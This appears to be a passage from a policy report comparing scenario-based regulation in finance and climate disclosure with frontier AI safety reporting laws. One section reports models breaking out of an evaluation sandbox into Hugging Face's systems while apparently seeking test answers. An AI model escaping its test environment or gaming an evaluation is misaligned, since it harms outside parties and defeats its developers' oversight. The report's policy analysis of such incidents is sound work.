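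Results depend as much on the form of the equation as on what modellers leave out. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year for 75 years without further warming. If warming reduces the level of output by 10%, the economy ends up 10% smaller than it would have been. If it instead reduces annual growth from 2% to 1%, the loss compounds and the economy ends up 52% smaller. Published estimates of the effect of severe warming on world output in 2100 range from a 73% loss to continued growth. The 73% figure comes from Ortec Finance, which provides climate scenarios to investors, and it may not be right. A filing that gives a single result without explaining the choice of model hides most of this uncertainty.

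Trust and colleagues collected a small sample of disclosures from large UK investors. One investor estimated that a "hot-house" world, with at least 3°C of warming, would lower its returns by 0.1% a year, compared with 0.2% for an orderly move to clean energy. At 0.1% a year, a portfolio would be worth only about 4% less after 40 years. All the investors that published hot-house results warned that they probably understated physical damage. Three others published no figures because they thought the methods were too limited.

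Many firms start from scenarios published by the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. The network has warned that results based on its scenarios may be too low, but Trust and colleagues fear that firms are "hiding behind" them. When ten firms report similar results, readers can also mistake the agreement for confirmation, even though all ten may have used the same model.

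### No decision depends on the result

Careful scenario analysis costs money, and a company has little reason to spend it if the results won't change its decisions. Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser quoted in the actuaries' report, observed that few boards of pension trustees had significantly changed their investments as a result of scenario analysis, and called it "an expensive exercise of little practical value". That is one adviser's impression, but the survey evidence in the same report does little to contradict it. Of 51 financial firms, 95% used scenarios to assess the financial impact of climate change and 80% used them to identify risks, but these figures don't show whether any firm acted differently as a result.

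A bank stress test is different because a supervisor can require a bank that does badly to hold more capital or pay out less to shareholders, so both the bank and the supervisor have a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

### Theories of ritual compliance

Several scholars have described ritual compliance, in which an organisation meets the form of a duty without doing or revealing what the duty was for. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, traces the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability and control. He argues that auditors often can't judge an activity such as teaching or medical care directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then produces paperwork that auditors can check. Staff may keep this paperwork separate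 from their real work, which Power calls decoupling, or the paperwork may begin to reshape the work, which he calls colonisation.

Power later extended the argument to risk management. He found that easily auditable risks received more attention than complex ones, according to a case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. The same could happen with scenario reports. Auditors of Australia's first mandatory climate reports read committee minutes, which can show that a board discussed a scenario but not that the scenario was severe enough.

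Power (2000) accepted that many of his theory's claims needed more empirical support. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses the criticism that he had sampled "on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they already showed the effect. A researcher who studies only empty audits can't learn how common they are or why other audits work. Anyone who judges climate reporting by its worst filings faces the same problem.

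In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle "fantasy documents". His examples include plans to deliver mail after a nuclear war and to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear power plant accident. Organisations use such plans to persuade the public, and sometimes themselves, that experts are in control. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke after the Gulf of Mexico blowout, for which BP appeared to have planned little beyond the device meant to prevent it. Clarke doesn't think greed is a sufficient explanation, since regulators and other agencies had also accepted the Alaska plan. He argues that society would be safer if organisations admitted what they can't control. A rule requiring every company to conclude that it is resilient would discourage that admission.

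Law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the broadest case against mandated disclosure. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed research on loan terms, medical consent, consumer contracts and other subjects, and concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". Lawmakers have to ask for the right information, companies have to assemble it honestly, and readers have to find, understand and use it. If each of those five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole process would succeed only 33% of the time. The paper also argues that disclosure can crowd out better regulation. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) went further, saying that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review, replied that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many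 situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

Their evidence applies only partly to scenario reports. They describe mandated disclosure as a way to protect "the naïve in dealing with the sophisticated", such as a patient choosing a treatment or a borrower signing a loan. Regulators and professional analysts, by contrast, read filings for a living and can ask for more information. But their expertise doesn't remove a company's reasons to resist the duty to disclose, and they can't analyse information the company has left out.

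### When planning changes conduct

These critics all judge a duty largely by what its documents achieve for readers or the public. But a dull document could still have come from useful work inside the company. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines laws that require companies to plan for a public goal but let them choose the methods. US food safety rules, for example, require meat processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each one, and record what they do when they exceed a limit.

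Requiring a company to write a plan can change what it does, because companies don't look for every profitable improvement. Suppose a factory would have to spend $50,000 to study its use of chemicals, and has a one-in-four chance of finding a change that would earn it $100,000. The factory's expected gain is only $25,000, so it doesn't do the study. If the same change would also spare its neighbours $400,000 of harm, the expected gain to everyone is $125,000, and the study is worth doing. If a law forces the factory to pay for the study, the factory will make any such change it finds, because the change itself is profitable.

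Massachusetts's toxics law requires large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify them. The plans are confidential and companies don't have to follow them, so the law relies on the planning itself to change what companies do. Generic public text would not mean that such a law had failed, because the public never sees the plans.

Coglianese and Lazer don't expect required planning to work everywhere. If a safety measure costs a company more than the company gains from it, planning alone won't make the company adopt it, and the company has a reason to treat the plan as a "paper exercise". The regulator then has to require action as well and be able to check it. Checking takes expertise, and they cite a 2002 report in which US government auditors said that many meat inspectors lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate companies' plans.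 Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these approaches can produce positive results, but that the results probably aren't large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

There is little evidence that climate scenarios have changed what companies do. Large UK companies that said scenarios informed their strategy often did not make clear how, though one Australian director tried to make the work useful to the board by cutting 20 scenarios to two.

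### Evidence from risk-factor sections

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed US companies to include a section on their main risks in their annual reports. Readers often make a similar complaint about these sections, that companies list every conceivable danger in standard language. If this were wholly true, the text would bear no relation to a company's actual risks and investors would ignore it.

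In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), Campbell and co-authors counted words associated with different kinds of risk in companies' risk-factor disclosures and compared the counts with measures of the risks each company already faced. Riskier companies disclosed more, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk that affected them most. The disclosures were also related to later share price volatility and to how investors valued the companies. Risk-factor sections can therefore contain information about a company's risks even when much of the language is standard. The study doesn't show that companies reveal risks nobody knew about, since a company with a history of lawsuits could write more about lawsuits.

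In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how specific companies' risk disclosures were. They used software to calculate the share of the text made up of names of people, places and organisations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times. In the cement maker's example, the passage about a carbon price of $150 a tonne would score well above the passage about "a range of climate scenarios", which would score zero. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

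Companies chose how specific to be, so better-run companies may have both written more specifically and been easier to assess. The measure also can't detect a scenario that is precise but mild, like Alyeska's, whose two pages were full of numbers. Still, the two studies together count against the claim that mandatory risk disclosure is worthless, and they support the narrower complaint that vague text gives investors less information than companies could provide.

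### How frontier AI developers compare

Frontier AI developers are few, and many outsiders already study them closely. That would weaken some causes of generic disclosure, but others would be stronger for them than for ordinary listed companies.

Letting AI developers choose their own scenarios would probably be a bigger problem, because readers would have no authoritative AI scenarios to compare them with. A developer could describe a capability jump just small enough for its existing safeguards to handle. It might well face more objections from outside researchers than a mid-sized manufacturer would, but those researchers would know less than the developer about its next model.

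Events are more likely to test a developer's plans for capability jumps. Developers release new models every few months, so one that described in January how it would respond to a much stronger model might have to carry out that plan by December, and a regulator could compare the response with the plan. A regulator couldn't make that comparison for a severe loss of control, which no developer has handled. Clarke's fantasy documents are most likely for this scenario, because a confident plan is easy to write and hard to test.

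Specific statements would be riskier for AI developers than for most companies that make climate disclosures. A detailed misuse scenario could show attackers which safeguards are weak. A description of expected capabilities could help rivals, and a written record that the developer foresaw a particular harm could help someone who later sues over it. Confidential reporting to a regulator would reduce the first two risks more than the third.

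Templates should be less of a problem for frontier AI developers because they can do the analysis themselves, and a regulator could easily spot copying among a handful of reports. Developers also have no standard damage function to share, which removes one source of false agreement. But without an accepted way to estimate harm, a developer could cite the uncertainty as a reason to give no estimate.

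Lawmakers would largely determine whether any decision depends on the result of a scenario analysis. Developers regularly decide whether to train or release a model, so a scenario report could inform a decision due within weeks, whereas many climate scenarios run to 2050. But a developer that delays a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Requiring firms only to plan is least effective in this situation, according to Coglianese and Lazer's analysis.

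A stronger duty would be more practical because there are few developers. Coglianese and Lazer point out that approving plans in advance becomes too expensive when a regulator has many sites to cover. A regulator overseeing only a few developers could review every scenario report closely if it had staff who could tell a demanding scenario from an easy one.

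## When the supervisor sets the scenario

Alyeska could plan for a large oil spill in calm weather because regulators had specified the size of the spill and little else. In parts of finance, an authority writes the whole scenario and every firm has to analyze it. Firms then can't choose a mild scenario, and readers can compare their results. The fullest public record of this approach comes from the annual stress test that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs on large banks.

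### One cycle of the US bank stress test

The Federal Reserve wants to know whether each bank would have enough capital in a severe recession. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

The 2025 test is the latest whose results set capital requirements. In its scenario, unemployment rose by 5.9 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by a third and share prices halved (Federal Reserve, 2025). The banks supplied detailed data on their loans, investments and income. The Federal Reserve ran the scenario and the data through its own models, which estimate, for example, how much credit card debt goes unpaid when unemployment reaches 10%. It projected losses of nearly $550 billion across 22 banks.

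The Federal Reserve generally doesn't use banks' own estimates. Banks with identical holdings therefore get identical projections for those holdings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025). Differences between banks' results come from the banks' own data.

The projected loss then becomes a capital requirement. The Federal Reserve projected that Citigroup's capital ratio would fall by as much as 3.2 percentage points. The rules add a year of planned dividends, roughly 0.4 points, which gave Citigroup a "stress capital buffer" of 3.6%. Every bank also has a minimum of 4.5%, and Citigroup has a surcharge of 3.5% because its failure could damage the world financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2025) lists Citigroup's total as 11.6%, or $11.60 of capital for every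 $100 of risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement of the figures (2025).

But the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%, and 12 of the 31 banks in that announcement were at this minimum. A slightly worse result might not have raised such a bank's buffer.

A bank can also argue with the supervisor. Morgan Stanley received a preliminary buffer of 5.1% in June 2025 and raised 14 objections. Federal Reserve specialists who had not worked on the models reviewed each objection. One was that the model for losses such as fraud and lawsuits relied on the bank's total assets and ignored its mix of businesses and its internal controls. The Federal Reserve replied that it had built the model for the whole industry and that the model had worked as intended. Treating all banks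 alike makes their results comparable, but a model that does so will fit some of them badly.

The Federal Reserve accepted two of the objections. One of its models had concentrated the losses on certain loans too early in the recession. The Federal Reserve had also assumed the default of Morgan Stanley's largest trading counterparty, which turned out to resemble the governments and international bodies that the test exempts. The corrections lowered the buffer to 4.3%, which reduces the bank's required capital by $800 million for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The published letter includes the arguments on both sides, with the bank's confidential figures redacted.

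### What investors learned from the results

Economists have used event studies to find out whether investors learn anything new from stress tests. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given the wider market's movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, should be close to zero if investors already knew the news.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied the first stress test, which covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies in spring 2009. Supervisors found that ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in all. Investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected had more negative abnormal returns. A verbal statement that a bank was weak or resilient would have left out the figures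 that were new to investors.

The 2009 test took place during a panic, and the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) covers the tests from 2009 to 2015 and addresses a flaw in the usual method of averaging abnormal returns across banks. If good news lifts one bank's shares by 2% and bad news lowers another's by 2%, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about both. Flannery and colleagues therefore measured the size of each movement regardless of direction. Share price movements and trading volume were both significantly larger than normal when results came out. The effects seemed largest for riskier and more indebted banks.

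*Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020) covers the same years and finds only weak evidence that the tests after 2009 affected share returns, though the cost of insuring against the banks' default fell when results came out. The two later studies conflict less than they seem to, because good news for some banks and bad news for others can cancel out in average returns. Still, the case that the results informed investors is strongest for 2009, when investors knew least. None of the three studies can show that the projected losses were right, since the recession in the scenario didn't happen.

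All the banks now pass, so a pass is little news, but their projected results still differ widely. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that JPMorgan Chase's capital ratio would fall from 14.6% to 12.6% and First Citizens' from 11.2% to 6.7%. Projected loan losses ranged from 0.7% of loans at Charles Schwab to 20.7% at Synchrony, which lends mainly through credit cards.

The test may also have changed what banks do. Large banks' capital ratios rose from about 5% in early 2009 to more than 13% at the end of 2024. According to GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who used to lead the Fed's bank supervision, said in a 2025 speech that the test had "directly contributed" to the increase and to better risk management. Other capital rules also became stricter over the same period, so the test can't explain the whole increase.

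### Lloyd's and its invented catastrophes

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups called syndicates insure large and unusual risks. Its main worry is that many syndicates will have insured against the same disaster without knowing it. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describes scenarios that Lloyd's uses to test each syndicate and the whole market. Every syndicate must estimate its losses from them. One scenario is a windstorm hitting Miami, and *Lloyd's RDS*, from the trade publication Insurance Insider ILS, put insured losses from it at $131 billion.

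Unlike a bank in the US test, a syndicate estimates its own losses, but the estimate limits how much business it can take on. Under the 2026 guidelines from Lloyd's, losses before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of the syndicate's required capital plus its forecast profit, and losses after reinsurance should not exceed 30%. A syndicate with £90 million of required capital and £10 million of forecast profit could therefore have losses of up to £80 million in a scenario. If it reached that limit, reinsurers would have to cover at least £50 million. If its estimate were £95 million, it would have to insure less property in the area.

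Syndicates send these estimates to Lloyd's, so researchers can't use share prices to test whether they contain new information. The estimates are useful to Lloyd's because it can add them up. Each syndicate knows its own exposure to a Miami storm, but only Lloyd's can see whether too many syndicates are exposed to the same storm.

Hurricanes have a long record of losses, but Lloyd's also writes scenarios for events that don't. In January 2026 a Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) panel reviewed progress on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop" (LMA, 2026). One difficulty it named was getting insurers to classify industries consistently, because losses can't be added up if two syndicates put the same factory in different categories. LMA's *EMWG*, a note on a committee meeting, mentions a refresh of the cyberattack scenarios and trouble running the UK flood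 scenario in a commercial model. A fixed scenario with no loss history can still show where exposures are concentrated, but its loss figures are less reliable.

### Living wills

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the largest US banks to file resolution plans, known as living wills, which explain how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The law sets the central event, the bank's failure, so the bank has to plan for it rather than claim that its strategy is resilient. The bank must say which parts it would sell or close, how much cash each part would need, and how essential services such as payments would continue in the meantime.

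Each plan has a short public section and a much longer confidential one. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, both review it. If both find a plan not credible, the bank must correct it. If the bank fails to, the agencies can impose tighter capital or liquidity rules or restrict its growth and activities.

They have used these powers. In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and published letters setting out the deficiencies. Four of the banks fixed theirs by the deadline. In December the agencies announced that Wells Fargo had not fixed two of its three deficiencies. The two concerned its legal structure and the services its units shared. The agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or buying non-bank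 subsidiaries. Wells Fargo submitted another plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

The rejections show that a regulator can judge a company's written plan without a loss figure or a pass mark, if it can name what is missing and do something about it. They don't show that the plans would work, and even a plan that satisfies reviewers can look too risky to use in a crisis. Switzerland's authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank collapsed in March 2023 they arranged a state-backed takeover by UBS instead.

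### The Bank of England's climate exercise

The closest comparison with climate filings is the exercise that the Bank of England ran on the largest UK banks and insurers in 2021 and 2022. It also covered climate change, but the Bank wrote the three scenarios itself (Bank of England, 2022). In the first, governments acted early. In the second, they delayed and then had to act abruptly. In the third, they did nothing more and warming continued unchecked.

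All the firms applied the scenarios to their existing loans, investments and insurance policies over thirty years, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Fixing the balance sheet in this way stopped firms from reporting a good result just by assuming they would sell the risky assets in time, though it is unrealistic, because no bank would keep the same borrowers for that long. The firms also filled in a questionnaire about how they managed climate risk.

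The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* provided for two rounds of submissions, the second at the Bank's discretion, so the Bank could send firms back to do more work. The Bank went ahead with the second round in February 2022 and focused on how firms would respond to each scenario. The firms got questions within months, whereas a company that publishes a vague climate filing may hear from its regulator a year later, if at all.

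The central bank concluded that the firms could probably bear the costs, which it estimated would reduce annual profits by an average of about 10–15%. It did not use the results to set capital requirements, and it published them only for the group as a whole, so investors could not use them to tell which of two banks was safer.

Its most useful result concerned people outside the firms. If governments took no further action, about 7% of UK households, or two million homes, could be left without insurance because insurers would refuse cover or charge too much. Green Alliance (2022), an environmental think tank, pointed out that those households might then struggle to get mortgages. Withdrawing from a flood-prone town can make sense for each insurer, and would look like good risk management in its own climate filing. Someone has to combine the insurers' answers to see the damage to homeowners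 and mortgage lenders.

The loss estimates were weaker. Firms had to model the losses themselves, and few banks had developed the means to do so in-house, according to a consultancy's summary, Forvis Mazars' *Results from the BoE Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario*. In its slides for the *Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, the Bank of England described scenario analysis as "still in its infancy", though it thought the exercise had already improved firms' data and methods. A common scenario removes one reason for differences between firms' results, but their models still differ. This exercise also started from the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System, which may understate losses, and an official scenario that is too mild affects every firm's estimates.

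### Predictable tests

A supervisor who sets the same kind of test every year lets firms prepare for only that kind. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for the last three years look very similar.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in house prices | 36% | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 55% | 50% | 58% |
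| Three-month interest rate | Falls to about 0% | Falls to about 0% | Falls to about 0% |

In all three years, the test assumed that short-term interest rates would collapse. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the test, but a test that assumed falling rates would have been a poor way to find its main weakness. The Federal Reserve has since run extra scenarios with different shocks, and in 2025 it estimated that the largest US banks would lose about $33 billion in a market shock that included hedge fund failures. Those results don't affect any bank's capital requirement, so banks have less reason to care about them.

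Glasserman and Tangirala found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016) that projected losses for each bank and type of loan were highly correlated from one year to the next. Such predictable results give investors less new information each time, and could also lead banks towards risks that the models miss.

Some evidence suggests that banks temporarily raise their capital ratios for stress tests. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared tested banks with untested ones. The tested banks' capital ratios rose more in the quarter when the test started, but the improvement reversed in later quarters. This suggests that some banks were preparing for the measurement date, though it doesn't show that they were less safe overall.

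The measurement date can affect the results even when nobody is preparing for it. The projected fall in the aggregate capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025, and the milder scenario explained only about 0.2 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from higher recent profits, which the models project into the future, and from unusual trading positions that some banks held for clients on the day in October 2024 when the Federal Reserve measured them. Judging by the published averages, Goldman Sachs's projected fall halved in one year, from about 5.5 points to 2.7.

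In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK insurers, gave them a test that was harder to rehearse. It released a scenario in stages over three weeks while the firms responded. Firms couldn't copy the previous year's answers because they didn't know what would happen next. The LMA (2026) described the test as a live "fire drill" that focused on how prepared and responsive firms were, not on checking their models.

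### The dispute over publishing the models

Banks had long complained that they couldn't see the models that set their capital requirements. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised more openness, and banking groups sued it the same month. They argued that keeping the models opaque broke federal law on how agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them.

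The arguments for openness are fairness and accuracy. A statement released by the Federal Reserve (2025) with the proposal argued that transparency would give people confidence in the test and that outside comments would improve the models. Morgan Stanley's appeal supports the point about outside comments, since the bank found two real faults without having the full models. Other banks might find more if they had them.

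Barr opposed the change. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) summarizes the warning that public comment on the models could encourage banks to game the test. A bank that knows how a model treats each asset can move into assets that the model rates as safer than they are. According to GARP, the Federal Reserve's side replied that examiners would watch for changes in banks' portfolios and act on them. That depends on examiners spotting the changes and being willing to challenge them.

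Barr (2026) added in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the comment process would make the tests "stagnate". He already had an example in the Federal Reserve's February 2026 decision to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. The Federal Reserve still ran the 2026 test on 32 banks and projected $708 billion of losses, but its *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) confirms that the results changed no bank's requirement.

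The 2026 timetable also gave banks more warning. The Federal Reserve has typically published its scenarios by mid-February, after the end-of-year date on which it measures capital. For 2026, it proposed them in October 2025, and the final versions were "substantially similar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Banks could therefore see most of the hypothetical recession about two months before the measuring date, though they had little reason to use that knowledge because the 2026 results didn't count.

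The Federal Reserve adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026; 凤凰网, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 2026). The public will be able to comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results, and banks with large trading businesses will be tested against two market shocks a year, with only the worse result counting. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

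Barr cast the dissenting vote. He has favoured making the test nonbinding and raising minimum capital instead, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, told reporters that the test was becoming hollow. He would use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to calculate capital.

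Barr and Appel have a point. When a formula turns the result into a requirement, banks have reason to take the test seriously, but also to sue over it, lobby about it and fit their portfolios to it. The Bank of England's exercise had no such formula and seems to have caused far less conflict, but firms also had less at stake in answering it well.

### What these regimes depend on

Frontier AI developers are few enough for a regulator to question each one, but most of the other conditions that help these regimes work are missing or weak.

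| Regime | Past losses to learn from | Common unit | Who does the modelling | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stress test | Decades of loan losses | Capital ratio | The supervisor | 32 banks in 2026 |
| Lloyd's scenarios | Many for storms, few for cyberattacks and war | Insured loss in money | Mostly the syndicates | All syndicates in one market |
| Living wills | Few failures of giant banks | None | The bank writes the plan and regulators judge it | Eight US banks in the 2016 review |
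| Bank of England climate exercise | Little on future warming | Loss in money | Mostly the firms | The largest UK banks and insurers |
| Frontier AI | Very little on severe harm | None | Nobody has an accepted model | A handful |

The lack of past losses matters most for numerical results. The Federal Reserve can defend a 17% loss rate on credit cards because it has records of how borrowers behaved in earlier recessions. Nobody has such records for a capability jump or a severe loss of control. An authority can still set the event and collect answers, as Lloyd's does for war, but Lloyd's can add up the answers because every syndicate reports in money. A monetary figure would capture some harms from a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, but it would be of little use in judging whether a developer could regain control of a system.

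A supervisor without its own model is less able to dispute a firm's answer. The Federal Reserve can tell a bank that its loss estimate is too low and say by how much. An AI regulator could test a developer's existing models, but it would have no independent way to calculate what the next one might do. It would probably depend on the developers' reasoning, as the Bank of England depended on the firms' climate models.

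The living wills and the live insurance test are therefore better precedents for AI than the US stress test. Reviewers in both look mainly at what a firm could do after the event, and they can judge much of that without knowing how likely the event is or what it would cost. A regulator could present every AI developer with the same hypothetical jump in capability and ask who would decide to stop a release, how soon, and with what authority. It could then check the answers against staff, records and a rehearsal. But the bank regulators could restrict Wells Fargo's business when its living will fell short, and an AI regulator that could only ask for another draft would have much less influence.

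## What frontier AI developers must already report, and to whom

Frontier AI developers already have to report on safety, mostly under rules that took effect in 2025 or 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the EU has its own rules for the most capable models. Developers have to describe much of what a scenario report would need, such as which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they plan to use. But none of these rules clearly requires them to show that their plans would still work if events moved faster than they expected.

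### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition covers loss of control and some misuse, but appears to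 exclude a cyberattack in which criminals closely direct the model.

A legislative analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the duties one by one. A large developer must:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved;
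- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The law leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company, but requires it to follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

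This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer breaks the law if it promises to delay a release until outsiders have tested the model and then doesn't wait. It can reduce that risk by promising only to "consider" outside testing, which commits it to almost nothing. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements, though statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

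Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of the bill that includes this requirement.

Another late change dropped the bill's requirement that developers publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. The final law requires them to send only summaries, and only to OES. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

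This change matters because a developer's strongest model is often one it hasn't released. If a new model turned out to be much more capable than planned, the company's own staff would probably use it first, so the most relevant report would go to Cal OES and the public wouldn't see it. But secrecy keeps sensitive details from attackers and rivals, and under the amendment, California already has a confidential channel that a scenario report could use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal where developers submit the summaries.

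However, a company has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so one that makes few assessments has little to send. Its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

### The incident that California's law did not cover

A serious incident has already tested the incident rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off to get an accurate result. The models broke out of the isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that the models had been looking for the answers to the test.

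SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also considered the breach below the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and told reporters that it had been in contact with law enforcement. But nobody outside the other developers knows how many similar incidents they have not disclosed.

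In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential data.

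That amendment would help authorities learn about breaches sooner. It would not require a developer to work out in advance what its test models could reach if they escaped, or whom it would have to warn. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI might have anticipated that delay if it had written a scenario in which models escape from an evaluation, because it would have had to state who at the company would notice and how soon.

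### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act requires the same frameworks and release reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can therefore largely reuse its California documents.

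New York is stricter in other respects. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The amendments also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to specify in more detail what a framework must contain. It mainly supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience reading plans for bad outcomes but little experience with AI.

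Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, whereas the final California and New York laws only require developers to disclose whether they used it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws also required third-party evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement.

### The EU's Code of Practice

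The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It also covers harms that the US laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. To show that they comply, developers can follow a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

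The Code comes closer than the US laws to requiring scenario analysis. Under its safety chapter, signatories should develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, though they choose an appropriate number and level of detail. A scenario might describe how an inexperienced attacker could use a model to shut down a hospital network. Developers use these scenarios when they assess how dangerous a particular model is.

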